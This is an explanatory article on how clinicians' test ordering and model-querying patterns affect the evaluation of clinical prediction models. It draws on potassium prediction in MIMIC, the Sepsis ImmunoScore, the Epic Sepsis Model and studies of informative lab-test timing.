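# How changes in clinicians' test ordering and model use affect clinical prediction models

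## What is the difference between querying a model on demand and running it on a schedule?

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's recorded data, such as age, pulse and blood results, to estimate the probability that the patient has or will develop a certain condition. Older models use a handful of variables chosen by experts, while newer ones use machine learning and draw on hundreds of entries in the electronic health record. Researchers have built models to detect sepsis early, to predict deaths in intensive care, and to spare patients blood tests whose results are easy to predict. A hospital can run such a model on a schedule or on demand. In scheduled use, the model makes predictions at fixed times or intervals, regardless of what clinicians suspect. In on-demand use, it makes a prediction only when a clinician orders a test or asks for one.

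Suppose a patient enters hospital at six on Sunday evening. A nurse draws blood at seven each morning, and the laboratory measures potassium because a low level can disturb the heart's rhythm. At three on Tuesday afternoon the patient feels weak, and the doctor, suspecting a problem, orders another potassium test. The patient goes home at noon on Wednesday with four potassium results on record, three from the routine morning draws and one from the test the doctor ordered.

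Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, built potassium models of both kinds from the records of intensive-care patients in Boston. Their scheduled model runs every 12 hours, starting 12 hours after admission, and estimates whether a potassium test in the next 12 hours would come back low. For the patient above, it would make five predictions, at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. on Monday and Tuesday and at 6 a.m. on Wednesday. Their on-demand model runs whenever a clinician orders a potassium test and estimates the result of that test, so it would make four predictions. A stricter version that ran only when a doctor ordered a test in addition to the routine ones would make one.

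The prediction time is when a model makes a prediction, and the horizon is the period after it that the prediction covers. The horizon is 12 hours for the scheduled potassium model and practically zero for the on-demand one. The label is the recorded outcome used to check the prediction later, here the laboratory's result. All four on-demand predictions have a label, but only three of the five scheduled ones do, because nobody drew blood on Monday night or Tuesday night. Label selection means that only some predictions get a label, depending on what clinicians chose to measure. Sherman and colleagues filled such gaps by carrying the last earlier result forward, in effect assuming that nothing had changed.

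A query is one run of the model for one patient, and the query pattern is which patients the hospital queries, when and how often. The clock and the list of admissions determine the query pattern under scheduled use, while clinicians' behaviour determines it under on-demand use. Clinicians can still influence a scheduled model through its inputs. If a worried doctor orders an extra test at three in the afternoon, the inputs to the scheduled run at six include the result. The values of a patient's measurements matter, and so may their timing and frequency, which are called the observation pattern.

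### What sets a model off

Engineers call the event that starts a prediction a trigger. The best-known model run on a schedule in American hospitals is the Epic Sepsis Model, a score for sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection). The health-record software recalculates it every 15 minutes for emergency and hospital patients, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) describe Stanford software that can run a model on demand when a clinician signs a laboratory order. They point out that the trigger determines which patients get a prediction and under which conditions, so researchers should choose it before they assemble their test data.

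*The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of triggering a prediction on the same records, from 19,976 admissions to general wards in Denmark. One version sampled each stay every six hours. Another took a sample whenever staff carried out an early-warning assessment, a bedside check that turns vital signs into a score for how ill the patient is. Both versions predicted whether sepsis would begin in the next 12 hours. The six-hourly samples contained one positive case for every 750 negative ones, while the on-demand samples contained one for every 244. Heart rate was missing from 37% of the six-hourly samples but from none of the on-demand ones, because staff measured it during the assessment that triggered the prediction.

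So the same wards and patients yielded a set of cases in which sepsis was three times as common and the inputs were far more complete. Demand was a fairly weak signal of concern there, because physicians decided day by day how often staff should assess each patient. The assessments therefore reflected both routine and concern, as the four potassium tests do.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Corbin and colleagues list the usual kinds: the inputs can change (covariate shift), the outcome can become more or less common (label shift), or the same inputs can come to mean a different risk (concept shift). A change in query pattern can cause any of these even if the hospital's patients stay the same. Sherman and colleagues raise this problem for their own on-demand model. Once clinicians have it, they may query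 it more often, perhaps every 12 hours, and the cases would then no longer resemble those in the test data.

### A score for patients whose doctor already suspects infection

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, is a clear example of on-demand use because clinicians order it as they would a laboratory test. It uses up to 22 inputs, including vital signs, routine blood results and two markers of inflammation, procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, to estimate the probability that a patient has sepsis or will have it within 24 hours. It also places the patient in one of four risk bands.

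Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, developed and tested the score only on adults for whom a clinician had ordered a blood culture, a test for microbes in the bloodstream. Patients also needed a suitable blood sample from within six hours of that order. The developers built the model on 2,366 patient encounters and tested it on 698 from hospitals whose data they had not used to build it.

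The results from those 698 are enough to explain most of the measures that hospitals use to judge a model. The makers deliberately avoid a single cut-off between normal and abnormal, but suppose a hospital treats the "high" and "very high" bands as a flag and the other two as no flag. The published counts then add up like this:

| | Sepsis within 24 hours | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 124 | 185 | 309 |
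| Not flagged | 27 | 362 | 389 |
| Total | 151 | 547 | 698 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags (124 of 151, or 82%). Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag (362 of 547, or 66%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome (124 of 309, or 40%). Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, stress that sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the outcome, which nobody knows at the prediction time, whereas PPV is conditional on the flag, which the doctor can see.

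All three depend on where the hospital puts the cut-off, but the AUROC does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome is scored above one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ImmunoScore reached 0.81 in these patients. Because the AUROC uses only the ranking, it cannot show whether the probabilities are right; as Van Calster and colleagues note, dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about one in five has the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for ovarian tumours that had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women, yet the number of malignant tumours was 23% higher than the sum of its predicted probabilities.

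Each encounter counts once in the ImmunoScore table because one culture order leads to one score. Scheduled use is harder to evaluate, because a single stay can produce hundreds of predictions and evaluators must decide which to count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the 15-minute score in two ways over 31,951 hospital stays. When they took the highest score from each stay (for patients with sepsis, the highest in the eight hours before it began), the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5%. When they went through the stays hour by hour and checked each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV about 4%. They think the first method overstates the score's performance, because it uses knowledge of when sepsis began to pick the prediction that counts.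 On-demand use avoids much of this problem, but it leaves the choice of cases to clinicians.

### Which patients the ImmunoScore results apply to

When clinicians order a culture, they are already selecting patients who are more likely to have sepsis, before the model runs. In the external test, 22% of patients had sepsis or soon developed it. In the four health systems where Wong and colleagues studied the 15-minute score, which covers nearly all patients, between 2.2% and 7.1% did. The two studies identified sepsis in slightly different ways and over different periods, but a gap this wide must come largely from which patients were included.

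The 82% is therefore the share of septic patients flagged among those whose doctor had already ordered a culture. A patient with sepsis whom nobody suspected never entered the study, so could not count as a miss. Bhargava and colleagues present the score as an aid once a clinician suspects infection, and contrast it with early-warning systems that screen patients without such suspicion. The FDA (2024), which regulates medical devices in the US, authorised the score for patients in whom a clinician suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture.

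If a hospital ignored those terms and ran the score on everybody, a smaller share of the patients with a "very high" score would have sepsis. In the external test, 23 of the 33 patients with that score (70%) had sepsis, and the score was 8.3 times as common among patients with sepsis as among those without. If that ratio held in a population in which 3% have sepsis, only about one in five patients with a "very high" score would have it. Even that estimate is probably too high, since there is no reason to expect the ratio to hold among patients who differ so much from those in the study. Many of them would get no score at all, because the software requires recent procalcitonin and C-reactive protein results, and doctors have little reason to order those tests for a patient who shows no sign of infection.

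A less obvious change could occur within the authorised group. Bhargava and colleagues concede that a culture order is an imperfect sign of suspicion. Some doctors order one with hardly any suspicion, while others suspect an infection and order none. If a hospital began to order cultures more freely, every new patient would still satisfy the rule, but on average they would be less likely to have sepsis. In the study, 32% of patients in the development data had sepsis, compared with 28% and 22% in the two test sets. Different ordering habits may not explain this spread, because the researchers derived the outcome automatically in the first cohort and had clinicians review the charts in the other two. The FDA requires the manufacturer to watch for changes in performance after launch and identify their sources, but under the present authorisation a hospital may not recalibrate the score to its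 own patients.

### Three things that using a model can change

The discussion so far has assumed that clinicians behave as they would without a model. If they act differently once they can see its predictions, the later data will change too. This change is called deployment feedback. It can arise through which patients the model is queried for, what is measured, or how patients are treated, and the potassium patient can illustrate all three.

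Suppose the doctor finds the on-demand model convenient and starts to query it for everyone on the ward. The mix of queried patients then changes, and most of them are now patients nobody is worried about.

Or suppose the model gives a low risk on Tuesday afternoon and the doctor skips the extra blood test. This changes what is measured, so the prediction never gets a label and the next scheduled prediction has one fewer potassium value among its inputs.

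If instead the model gives a high risk, the doctor may give the patient a potassium tablet before the nurse draws blood. The tablet raises the patient's potassium, so the test comes back normal and a correct warning is recorded as a false alarm.

This discussion focuses on querying and measurement. Treatment has a large literature of its own, but it matters here where it mixes with the other two, as in sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if organ function had worsened and clinicians had both taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do those two things therefore makes the patient more likely to be labeled septic, but it also makes that label less likely if the antibiotics arrive early enough to protect the patient's organs.

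## Does prediction get harder when it happens only at a test order?

In the potassium study from Boston, the model that ran only when a clinician ordered a test did clearly worse than the one that ran on a schedule. Sherman and colleagues thought this was because of clinicians' behaviour, since ordering a test suggests that the clinician expects the result to have changed. That may be part of the reason, but the two versions also differed in how the researchers made the labels, how far ahead the models predicted and how often the inputs included an earlier potassium result. These differences could account for much of the gap.

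### How the two potassium models compared

The researchers used MIMIC-III, a public database covering 12 years of intensive-care admissions at one hospital. They kept the 49,354 adult admissions with at least one potassium test and counted a result as low if it was below 3.5 millimoles per litre, the bottom of the normal range.

Each example consisted of 1,222 features (input variables) summarising the patient's demographics, medications, laboratory results, vital signs and fluids over the 12 hours before the prediction. If a patient had several glucose results in that time, the features included the lowest, the mean and the highest. The model was a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score. The researchers chose a simple model because they wanted to study the set-up rather than maximise accuracy. They randomly assigned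 75% of admissions to training and 25% to testing, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times with new random splits.

| Version | When the model runs | Examples | Low results | Share low | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Every 12 hours after admission | 2,831,268 | 256,891 | 9.1% | 0.829 |
| On demand | At each potassium test | 649,949 | 69,723 | 10.7% | 0.738 |

The standard deviation across the 100 splits was 0.003 or less, so random variation between splits cannot explain a gap of 0.09. Sherman and colleagues found the result "somewhat expected", even though the on-demand model has the shorter horizon. Potassium is easy to predict in a patient whose level has been steady for three days, but a doctor has little reason to order an extra test for that patient. If doctors order tests when they think something has changed, on-demand use selects the patients whose past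 values are least useful for prediction. Sherman and colleagues also note that the two tasks are very different and that the two figures are not necessarily comparable.

### Did the clinicians expect a change?

The shares of low results, 9% and 11%, are close. If clinicians had ordered tests mainly when they suspected low potassium, the difference might have been wider, like the threefold difference for sepsis on the Danish wards.

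The closeness of the two percentages is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because nobody knows how many patients had low potassium in the hours when no one drew blood. The 9% comes from the same laboratory results as the 11%, except that the researchers counted many of them several times. For each on-demand result without low potassium, the scheduled set has 4.4 examples, but for each low result it has only 3.7. Doctors probably recheck a low potassium sooner, so a new result replaces it sooner.

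A bigger problem with the paper's explanation is that many of the orders were probably routine. There were about 13 potassium tests per admission. Another model by the same researchers, which predicted death once a day, made about ten predictions per admission, so the average stay lasted roughly ten days, with about 1.3 potassium tests a day. The daily number can vary a lot, since a very sick patient may have four tests in one day. But the paper notes that hospitals order many laboratory tests on a standard 24-hour schedule, with discretionary tests on top. We can learn little about what the doctor expects from a test that happens every morning. If suspicion explains the whole gap, the discretionary tests must be hard enough to predict to lower the score for all the tests combined.

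### Labels that were already among the inputs

When no new result followed a scheduled prediction, the researchers used the last earlier result as the label, a rule they call "copy-and-hold". For the patient with four potassium tests, the scheduled model runs at 6 p.m. on Monday and nobody draws blood that night, so the label is a copy of Monday's 7 a.m. result. The inputs cover 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., so they already include the value that the model has to predict. The same thing happens at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, when the label is a copy of the 3 p.m. result.

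The share of labels that were copies rather than new results depends on how often the model ran. If it ran every 12 hours, as the paper states, each test fell within the horizon of only one prediction, so at most 649,949 of the 2,831,268 labels (23%) could be new results and at least 77% would be copies. That interval is doubtful, though, because the scheduled set has about 57 examples per admission, and a ten-day stay should produce only about 20 at 12-hour intervals. An interval of roughly four hours would fit the total better. Each test could then be the label for about three overlapping predictions, and the share of copies could be as low as 30%.

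Copied labels would matter even if they made up only 30% of the examples. To estimate their effect, we can assume that the scheduled model ranked the copied cases perfectly and the measured ones no better than the on-demand model did, with an AUROC of 0.738. We can also assume that low results were equally common in both groups, and that the AUROC for pairs with one case from each group was halfway between 0.738 and 1. Copied labels in 35% of the examples would then be enough to raise the overall AUROC to 0.829. Perfect ranking is too generous an assumption because some labels were copied from results more than 12 hours old, which the inputs do not cover. The calculation shows only that copying could plausibly have produced a gap of this size.

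Potassium often stays much the same for half a day. In *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series*, Mehdizavareh, Santangelo and colleagues (2026) forecast 13 laboratory values for intensive-care patients and scored the forecasts only against results that staff had measured. Repeating the last value was a strong method on the first day, though it soon got worse. Many of the copied labels in the Boston study were therefore probably about right. But a copied label agrees with the earlier result even when the patient's potassium has changed, so the scheduled test leaves out the unnoticed changes that would have counted as errors.

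*Actionwave* (Peng, Hobley and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that use heart tracings and other bedside signals, instead leaves a prediction unlabeled when the records do not establish the outcome. One of its emergency-department tasks is to predict high potassium on a test that is still pending, which is on-demand use with a measured label. The scores on this task cannot answer the Boston question because the inputs are so different.

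### Where was the last potassium result?

The 12-hour limit on inputs may also have put the on-demand model at a disadvantage. When the model runs at 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the patient's last potassium result is 24 hours old, which is too old to include. On Wednesday morning the last result is 16 hours old, so it is excluded again. Of the patient's four on-demand predictions, only the one at 3 p.m. on Tuesday has an earlier potassium value as an input. Sherman and colleagues don't describe any step for including older values.

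Losing earlier test results is serious because they are often among the best predictors of the next one. Mohammad, Theisen-Toupal and Arnaout searched ten years of records from the same Boston hospital for simple rules that predict blood results (*Advantages and Limitations of Anticipating Laboratory Test Results*, 2014). For repeat tests, the best predictor was almost always the previous result of the same test, and their rule for low potassium depended mainly on the last potassium result. Valderrama, Niven and colleagues found something similar in 17 intensive care units in Alberta (*Predicting Abnormal Laboratory Blood Test Results in the Intensive Care Unit*, 2022). They gave their models the probability of another normal result after a given run of normal ones, and this ranked first or second among the inputs for 17 of 18 tests. Both groups checked their predictions only against measured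 results.

On-demand prediction of potassium can also work much better than it did in Boston. In *Prevalence and Predictability of Low-Yield Inpatient Laboratory Diagnostic Tests*, Xu, Hom and colleagues (2019) predicted results at Stanford from data recorded before each order. For potassium tests that clinicians ordered separately rather than in a panel, the AUROC was 0.81, close to the Boston figure for scheduled use. When a recent value was missing, they carried the last one forward as an input. This is harmless because the label was still a new laboratory result.

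Xu's team also had the advantage of trying several kinds of model, including some that can capture more complicated patterns than a linear model can, and of using more of the patient's history. They predicted any abnormal potassium, high or low, in hospital patients generally. So 0.81 and 0.738 are no more comparable than Boston's own two figures. But if clinicians' suspicion in itself made on-demand prediction hard, the effect should be clearest in potassium tests ordered on their own.

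On-demand prediction was also no harder on the Danish wards. The best of five algorithms in the study by Lauritsen and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.779 when staff assessments triggered the predictions and 0.756 when the model ran every six hours. The confidence intervals overlap, so there is no clear difference between the two. These results are only loosely comparable with Boston's, because the Danish model predicted sepsis rather than potassium and the staff assessments were only a weak sign of concern.

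### The separate mistake of looking back from the outcome

Sherman and colleagues wrote mainly about a different error, choosing the prediction time by working backwards from the outcome. Their clearest example is death in hospital. They took each patient's data from 24 hours before death or, for survivors, 24 hours before discharge, and got an AUROC of 0.963. No hospital could use a model this way, because nobody knows which patients are 24 hours from death or discharge. Choosing the time this way also makes the test too easy, since a patient about to go home usually looks very different from one about to die. *Temporal bias in case-control design* describes the same flaw in medical studies that compare people with and without a disease. Such studies give too much weight to features that appear close to the outcome.

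For potassium, the researchers trained and evaluated a model on predictions placed 12 hours before a test, and it had an AUROC of 0.897. On the scheduled examples, the same model's AUROC fell to 0.740, well below the 0.829 of the model they had trained on a schedule. Evaluating the model only at times counted back from a test therefore overstated how well it would perform in realistic use.

This 0.740 is close to the on-demand model's 0.738, but they measure different things. A hospital can run the on-demand model when a test is ordered, because the order comes before the result and using the model doesn't require looking back from the outcome.

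The looking-back result raises a question about the paper's explanation. The looking-back set had 644,371 examples, and the on-demand set had 649,949. Both took one example per potassium test, and 10.7% of results were low in each, so they must consist of nearly the same tests, ordered for the same reasons. Yet the model scored 0.897 with information that was 12 hours old and only 0.738 with information up to the time of the order. If clinicians' reasons for ordering made these results hard to predict, the results should also have been hard to predict from 12 hours earlier.

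The paper does not discuss this. Perhaps the inputs were assembled differently in the two versions, or a later result leaked into the earlier data, but the paper does not give enough detail to tell. Until someone explains the discrepancy, 0.738 is weak evidence that test orders select difficult cases.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The Boston comparison changed the training data, the test cases, the prediction horizon and the source of the labels all at once. A better experiment would train one model, freeze it, and test it on both query patterns using only results the laboratory had measured.

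Routine blood draws make this possible because they happen on a schedule and still produce a label. The evaluators would run the model at every routine morning draw for the scheduled pattern, and at every extra test a clinician ordered for the on-demand pattern. In both cases, the horizon would be practically zero and the inputs would always include the last potassium result and its age. If clinicians' suspicion makes prediction harder, the AUROC should be lower for the extra tests. If the Boston gap came mostly from copied labels and missing inputs, the two AUROCs should be close.

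The evaluators should also score the simplest method, repeating the last result. Xu's team got an average AUROC of 0.67 this way across the tests that clinicians ordered individually, against 0.77 for their best models. If the simple method did much worse on extra tests than on routine ones, that would support the idea that clinicians order extra tests when values have changed.

A further check would measure the effect of copying directly. The evaluators would run the frozen model every 12 hours and keep only the predictions that a real test followed. They would score each prediction once against the new result and once against the previous result, as if the new test had never happened. The patients, inputs and predictions would be identical, so any difference in AUROC would come from the labels.

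Some problems would remain. Hospital records do not always show which tests were routine, and an order outside the usual hours may follow a protocol. Patients who get extra tests are also likely to be sicker and more varied, which can change the AUROC even if the model works equally well for each type of patient. In their viewpoint *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) warn that a difference in scores cannot by itself measure the contribution of clinical judgement, because changing which queries count also changes the patients and how common the outcome is. They recommend comparing similar patients over the same prediction horizon and accounting for repeated predictions on the same patient. For potassium, that would mean matching routine and extra tests on factors such as the last result, the time since that result and the severity of illness.

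Measured labels also provide no direct information about untested patients. One remedy is to give more weight to the tested patients who most resemble them. In *Accounting For Informative Sampling When Learning to Forecast Treatment Outcomes Over Time* (2023), Vanderschueren, Curth and colleagues do this when training a model. They weight each measurement by the inverse of its estimated probability of being taken at that moment, given the patient's record. If similar patients have a one in four chance of a test, each test among them counts four times. An evaluator could use the same weights to estimate how a scheduled model performs over all its predictions.

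The method requires every kind of patient to have some chance of a test, and the record to contain any reasons for testing that are related to the result. If a nurse asks for a potassium test because the patient looks weak, and nobody writes that down, weighting the recorded data cannot correct for it. Drawing blood at random times would avoid the problem, but it would mean extra blood draws for patients who may not need them.

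### What if clinicians query the model more often?

Sherman and colleagues expect the on-demand model's performance to change if clinicians query it more often, but they do not say whether it would improve or worsen. Their explanation for the gap implies that it should improve, because the extra queries would add stable patients, who are easy to predict. If the gap came from copied labels instead, there is no reason to expect that improvement.

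It also matters whether the extra queries lead to extra tests. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) defines "clinical presence shift" as a change in what clinicians record and when, while the patients and their underlying risks stay the same. If doctors responded to the potassium model by testing more or less often, they would cause such a shift. The model's inputs would change, and so could the risk associated with a given set of recorded values.

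If clinicians queried the model more but ordered the same tests as before, the patients' records would not change. The new queries would have no measured labels, so an AUROC based only on laboratory results would stay the same, however well the model performed on those queries.

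## What does a clinician's decision to order a test reveal?

When a doctor orders an extra potassium test because a patient looks weak, the order adds information to the record before the laboratory measures anything. A model may have no input for how weak the patient looked or for the doctor's judgment that potassium was worth checking, but it can use the order.

A test order is informative when knowing about it changes the probability of an outcome given the rest of the record, so that P(outcome | record, order) differs from P(outcome | record). This happens because clinicians notice things that nobody records in a form a model can use, such as grey skin, new confusion, or a daughter who says her father is not himself. A worried doctor may order a test they would otherwise skip, repeat one sooner than usual, or request a blood draw at two in the morning.

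Sicker patients therefore have more data in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) counted the days with laboratory results for 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic at three affiliated city hospitals. Patients with a severe disease that constantly threatened their lives (class 4 on the scale anaesthetists use to grade general health) had five times as many days with results as healthy patients (class 1). Researchers who include only patients with plenty of data will therefore study a sicker group.

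### How routine tests dilute the signal

Many orders, such as the patient's routine 7 a.m. potassium tests, reveal much less than this. According to *SmartAlert* (Liang et al., 2025), hospitals commonly repeat tests that are unlikely to yield anything useful.

A model can lose most of the information in a test order if its data don't distinguish routine tests from extra ones. Suppose a ward has 100 patients, ten of whom are getting worse. Every patient has a potassium test in the morning. In the afternoon, doctors order another for half of the patients who are getting worse and a tenth of the others, which makes 5 + 9 = 14 extra tests. Of the patients with an extra test, 5 in 14 (36%) are getting worse, compared with 10% of those who had a morning test. If the record shows only that a test took place, 15 of the 114 tests come from patients who are getting worse, so the probability given a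 recorded test is only 13%.

The model can recover much of the information in a clinician's decision to order a test without a record of the reason. A second test eight hours after the first is almost certainly extra rather than routine, so the time since the last test separates the two kinds fairly well. The time of day also helps if the model can learn the ward's timetable.

Routine testing is also informative, because schedules differ between settings. Intensive care units test more often than ordinary wards, and a clinic may test once a year. A model that learns from the number of tests may therefore have learned mainly where the patient is being treated. The setting is related to how ill the patient is, but it does not show that a clinician newly suspected a problem.

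### When the time of a test predicted more than its result

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that test orders can matter more than results. Earlier researchers had found such effects for a few tests at a time. Agniel and colleagues examined 272 common laboratory tests, using data from all 669,452 inpatients and outpatients treated at two large Boston hospitals during a one-year period spanning 2005 and 2006. The outcome was whether the patient was recorded as alive three years after that period ended.

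They first found that, after adjusting for age, sex and race, simply having had a test was related to survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. Blood gas tests, which doctors mostly use in people with serious breathing or circulation problems, had some of the strongest associations with death. For the other 22, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. These included cholesterol tests and the prostate test PSA, which doctors at both hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups, so most men who had a PSA test were well enough to come in for one.

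The second experiment compared the result of a test with its timing. For each patient and each test, the researchers picked one measurement at random and looked up the previous one of the same kind. One set of models received the two results and whether the laboratory had flagged them as high or low. Another received the hour and weekday of each test and the time between them. The white blood cell count, which rises in many infections, shows how far the two can diverge:

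| White-cell result | When the test took place | Alive at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 a.m. | 85.4% |
| Low | 4 p.m. | 93.0% |
| High | 4 p.m. | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the last one | 78.9% |
| Low | At least a year after the last one | 97.4% |
| High | At least a year after the last one | 95.3% |

Agniel and colleagues found that patients with a normal test result at 4 a.m. did worse than patients with an abnormal result at 4 p.m. Their explanation is that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night.

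Enough patients had two measurements for 210 tests. For 36 of these tests, neither the results nor the timing improved on age, sex and race as predictors of survival. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 (68%) of the remaining 174. The results were still useful, since the best model for 127 tests used both. The interval between two tests was most often the best single predictor (for 76 tests, compared with 56 for the result), as one would expect if it separates extra tests from routine ones.

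Clinicians' suspicion probably explains less of this pattern than the table suggests. The patients ranged from people at an annual check-up to people in intensive care, and early-morning tests came much more often from inpatients. Many of the 4 a.m. samples may have been routine draws, taken early so that results would be ready for the morning round. If so, the hour mainly separates inpatients from other patients. Agniel and colleagues found that the clinical setting explained some, but not all, of the link between hour and survival.

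The pattern could even reverse within a single ward. For the patient with four potassium tests, the early draws are routine and the afternoon draw reflects a clinician's worry. If a model trained on both hospitals' patients had learned that early tests are a bad sign, it would misinterpret the timing of his tests.

The researchers deliberately used simple models, each with one kind of test and none of the patient's diagnoses or medicines, so the 68% applies to raw laboratory data. A fuller model would already include much of the information that timing provides. Some substances in the blood also rise and fall over the day, so the hour of a test carries biological information too. The finding still held when the researchers predicted readmission within 30 days instead of survival, with timing predicting better than the results for 56 of 70 tests.

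### Can a model do without the results altogether?

A 2026 preprint took the comparison further by building full prediction models from ordering patterns alone. It used MIMIC-IV, the successor to the Boston database in the potassium study, with 305,732 admissions to the whole hospital. One model received laboratory results and vital signs, a second received the patterns of testing, and a third received both. All three used LightGBM, a method that adds up the output of many small decision trees. These are the AUROCs on admissions that the researchers had held back from training:

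| Outcome | Values | Ordering patterns | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| Death in hospital | 0.932 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.882 | 0.835 | 0.888 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.705 | 0.702 | 0.705 |

For sepsis, a model that used data on how staff had tested patients ranked them by risk almost as well as one that used the test results. The gap between the models was wider for kidney injury, perhaps because doctors measure creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, in nearly everyone, and creatinine levels largely define the condition.

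The outcomes depend on the orders, since doctors mostly diagnose kidney injury from creatinine tests and the usual research definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers removed the most suspect inputs and retrained the models. Without creatinine orders, the ordering model for kidney injury fell from 0.835 to 0.833. Without the markers for antimicrobial drugs, the ordering model for sepsis fell from 0.913 to 0.897. The values model for sepsis also fell, from 0.923 to 0.915, so it too had been using a record of treatment. These checks make it unlikely that the outcome definitions explain the whole result, but removing one kind of order leaves in place all the others that doctors place when they suspect the same condition.

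The researchers also trained a neural network on the number of measurements in each four-hour block, to test whether the exact sequence of tests held more information than simple summaries of how often staff measured. For sepsis, the sequence did not improve on the summaries (0.912 for both). This is consistent with a signal that comes largely from how closely staff monitor a patient, which depends partly on the ward.

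Another 2026 study using the same database reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its researchers suspected that sepsis models mostly learn how much care a patient receives, and they registered this hypothesis and their thresholds before looking at the data, which covered 65,241 intensive-care stays. A logistic regression given only measures of care intensity had an AUROC of 0.660, below the 0.70 they had required to confirm the hypothesis, although a more flexible model reached 0.729. Removing those measures from a full model with an AUROC of 0.901 lowered it by only 0.003.

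The difference in patients may explain much of the disagreement. Intensive care staff test everyone often, largely on a schedule, so the number of tests does little to distinguish between patients. In the whole-hospital comparison, only about a fifth of admissions included any intensive care, and close monitoring alone would set those patients apart. This explanation remains a guess because the studies also built their inputs differently. In an exploratory analysis of 208 American hospitals, the registered study found that removing care intensity reduced performance by 0.076, far more than in Boston, so the strength of the signal evidently depends on the hospital.

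The two agree that ordering patterns add very little once a model has the test values. But a model built on values still depends on clinicians, because a lactate result exists only if somebody ordered the test. Unless the developers hide which values are missing, a table of results also shows which tests were ordered.

### The sepsis score that may have borrowed doctors' suspicion

For predicting survival over years, it hardly matters whether the information comes from a blood test result or from the concern that led the doctor to order the test. It matters a great deal for an early warning, because if a score rises when the doctor orders a blood culture, the doctor gets an alert a few minutes later about something they already suspected.

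In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues looked for this in the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to produce a risk, and antibiotics were among its inputs. The University of Michigan's hospital had been running it every 20 minutes, so the researchers could use the scores it had produced during 77,582 hospital stays between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of those stays (4.9%).

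For each stay, the researchers took the model's highest score up to a cutoff and calculated the AUROC from these scores. They first used discharge as the cutoff, then the time when the patient met the criteria for sepsis. In the strictest version, they used an earlier cutoff if a clinician had already ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. They treated the first of these orders as a sign that somebody had recognised the problem. Such an order came before the sepsis criteria were met in 85% of the stays with sepsis.

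| Scores that counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sensitivity and PPV are calculated at the hospital's own alert threshold, a score of six. In the last row, the PPV of 5% is about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so an alert that came before the clinicians acted gave them almost no information about the patient's risk of sepsis.

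Tuttle and colleagues note that published AUROCs for the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83. Kamran and colleagues got a wider range from one hospital and one set of scores by changing only which scores they counted.

Of the four orders, blood cultures mattered most. Ending the evaluation at the first culture order alone gave 0.53, while ending it at the first order for fluids alone gave 0.61, barely below the original result. Doctors order a culture when they suspect an infection, but they give fluids for many reasons. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the team suspected some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

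### Other reasons for the fall to 0.47

The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 would be expected if the model relied on clinicians' orders, but roughly the same drop would be expected if sepsis is harder to predict earlier. When the first of the four orders was placed, a typical septic patient's record held 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. The patient was also less ill at that point, and so more similar to other patients.

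Kamran and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They sorted the septic patients into five groups by how many orders their records held when treatment began, and the score performed worse before treatment in every group. But the gap was smaller in groups with more orders, so a shortage of data was probably part of the problem.

They also built a comparison model that used no clinicians' orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits. Its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This fall of 0.09 suggests that more than half of the Epic model's fall of 0.15 was unrelated to the orders. The remaining 0.06 is a reasonable but rough estimate of how much of the Epic model's performance came from clinicians' suspicion, because the two models differed in other ways and nursing scores can also reflect nurses' worry.

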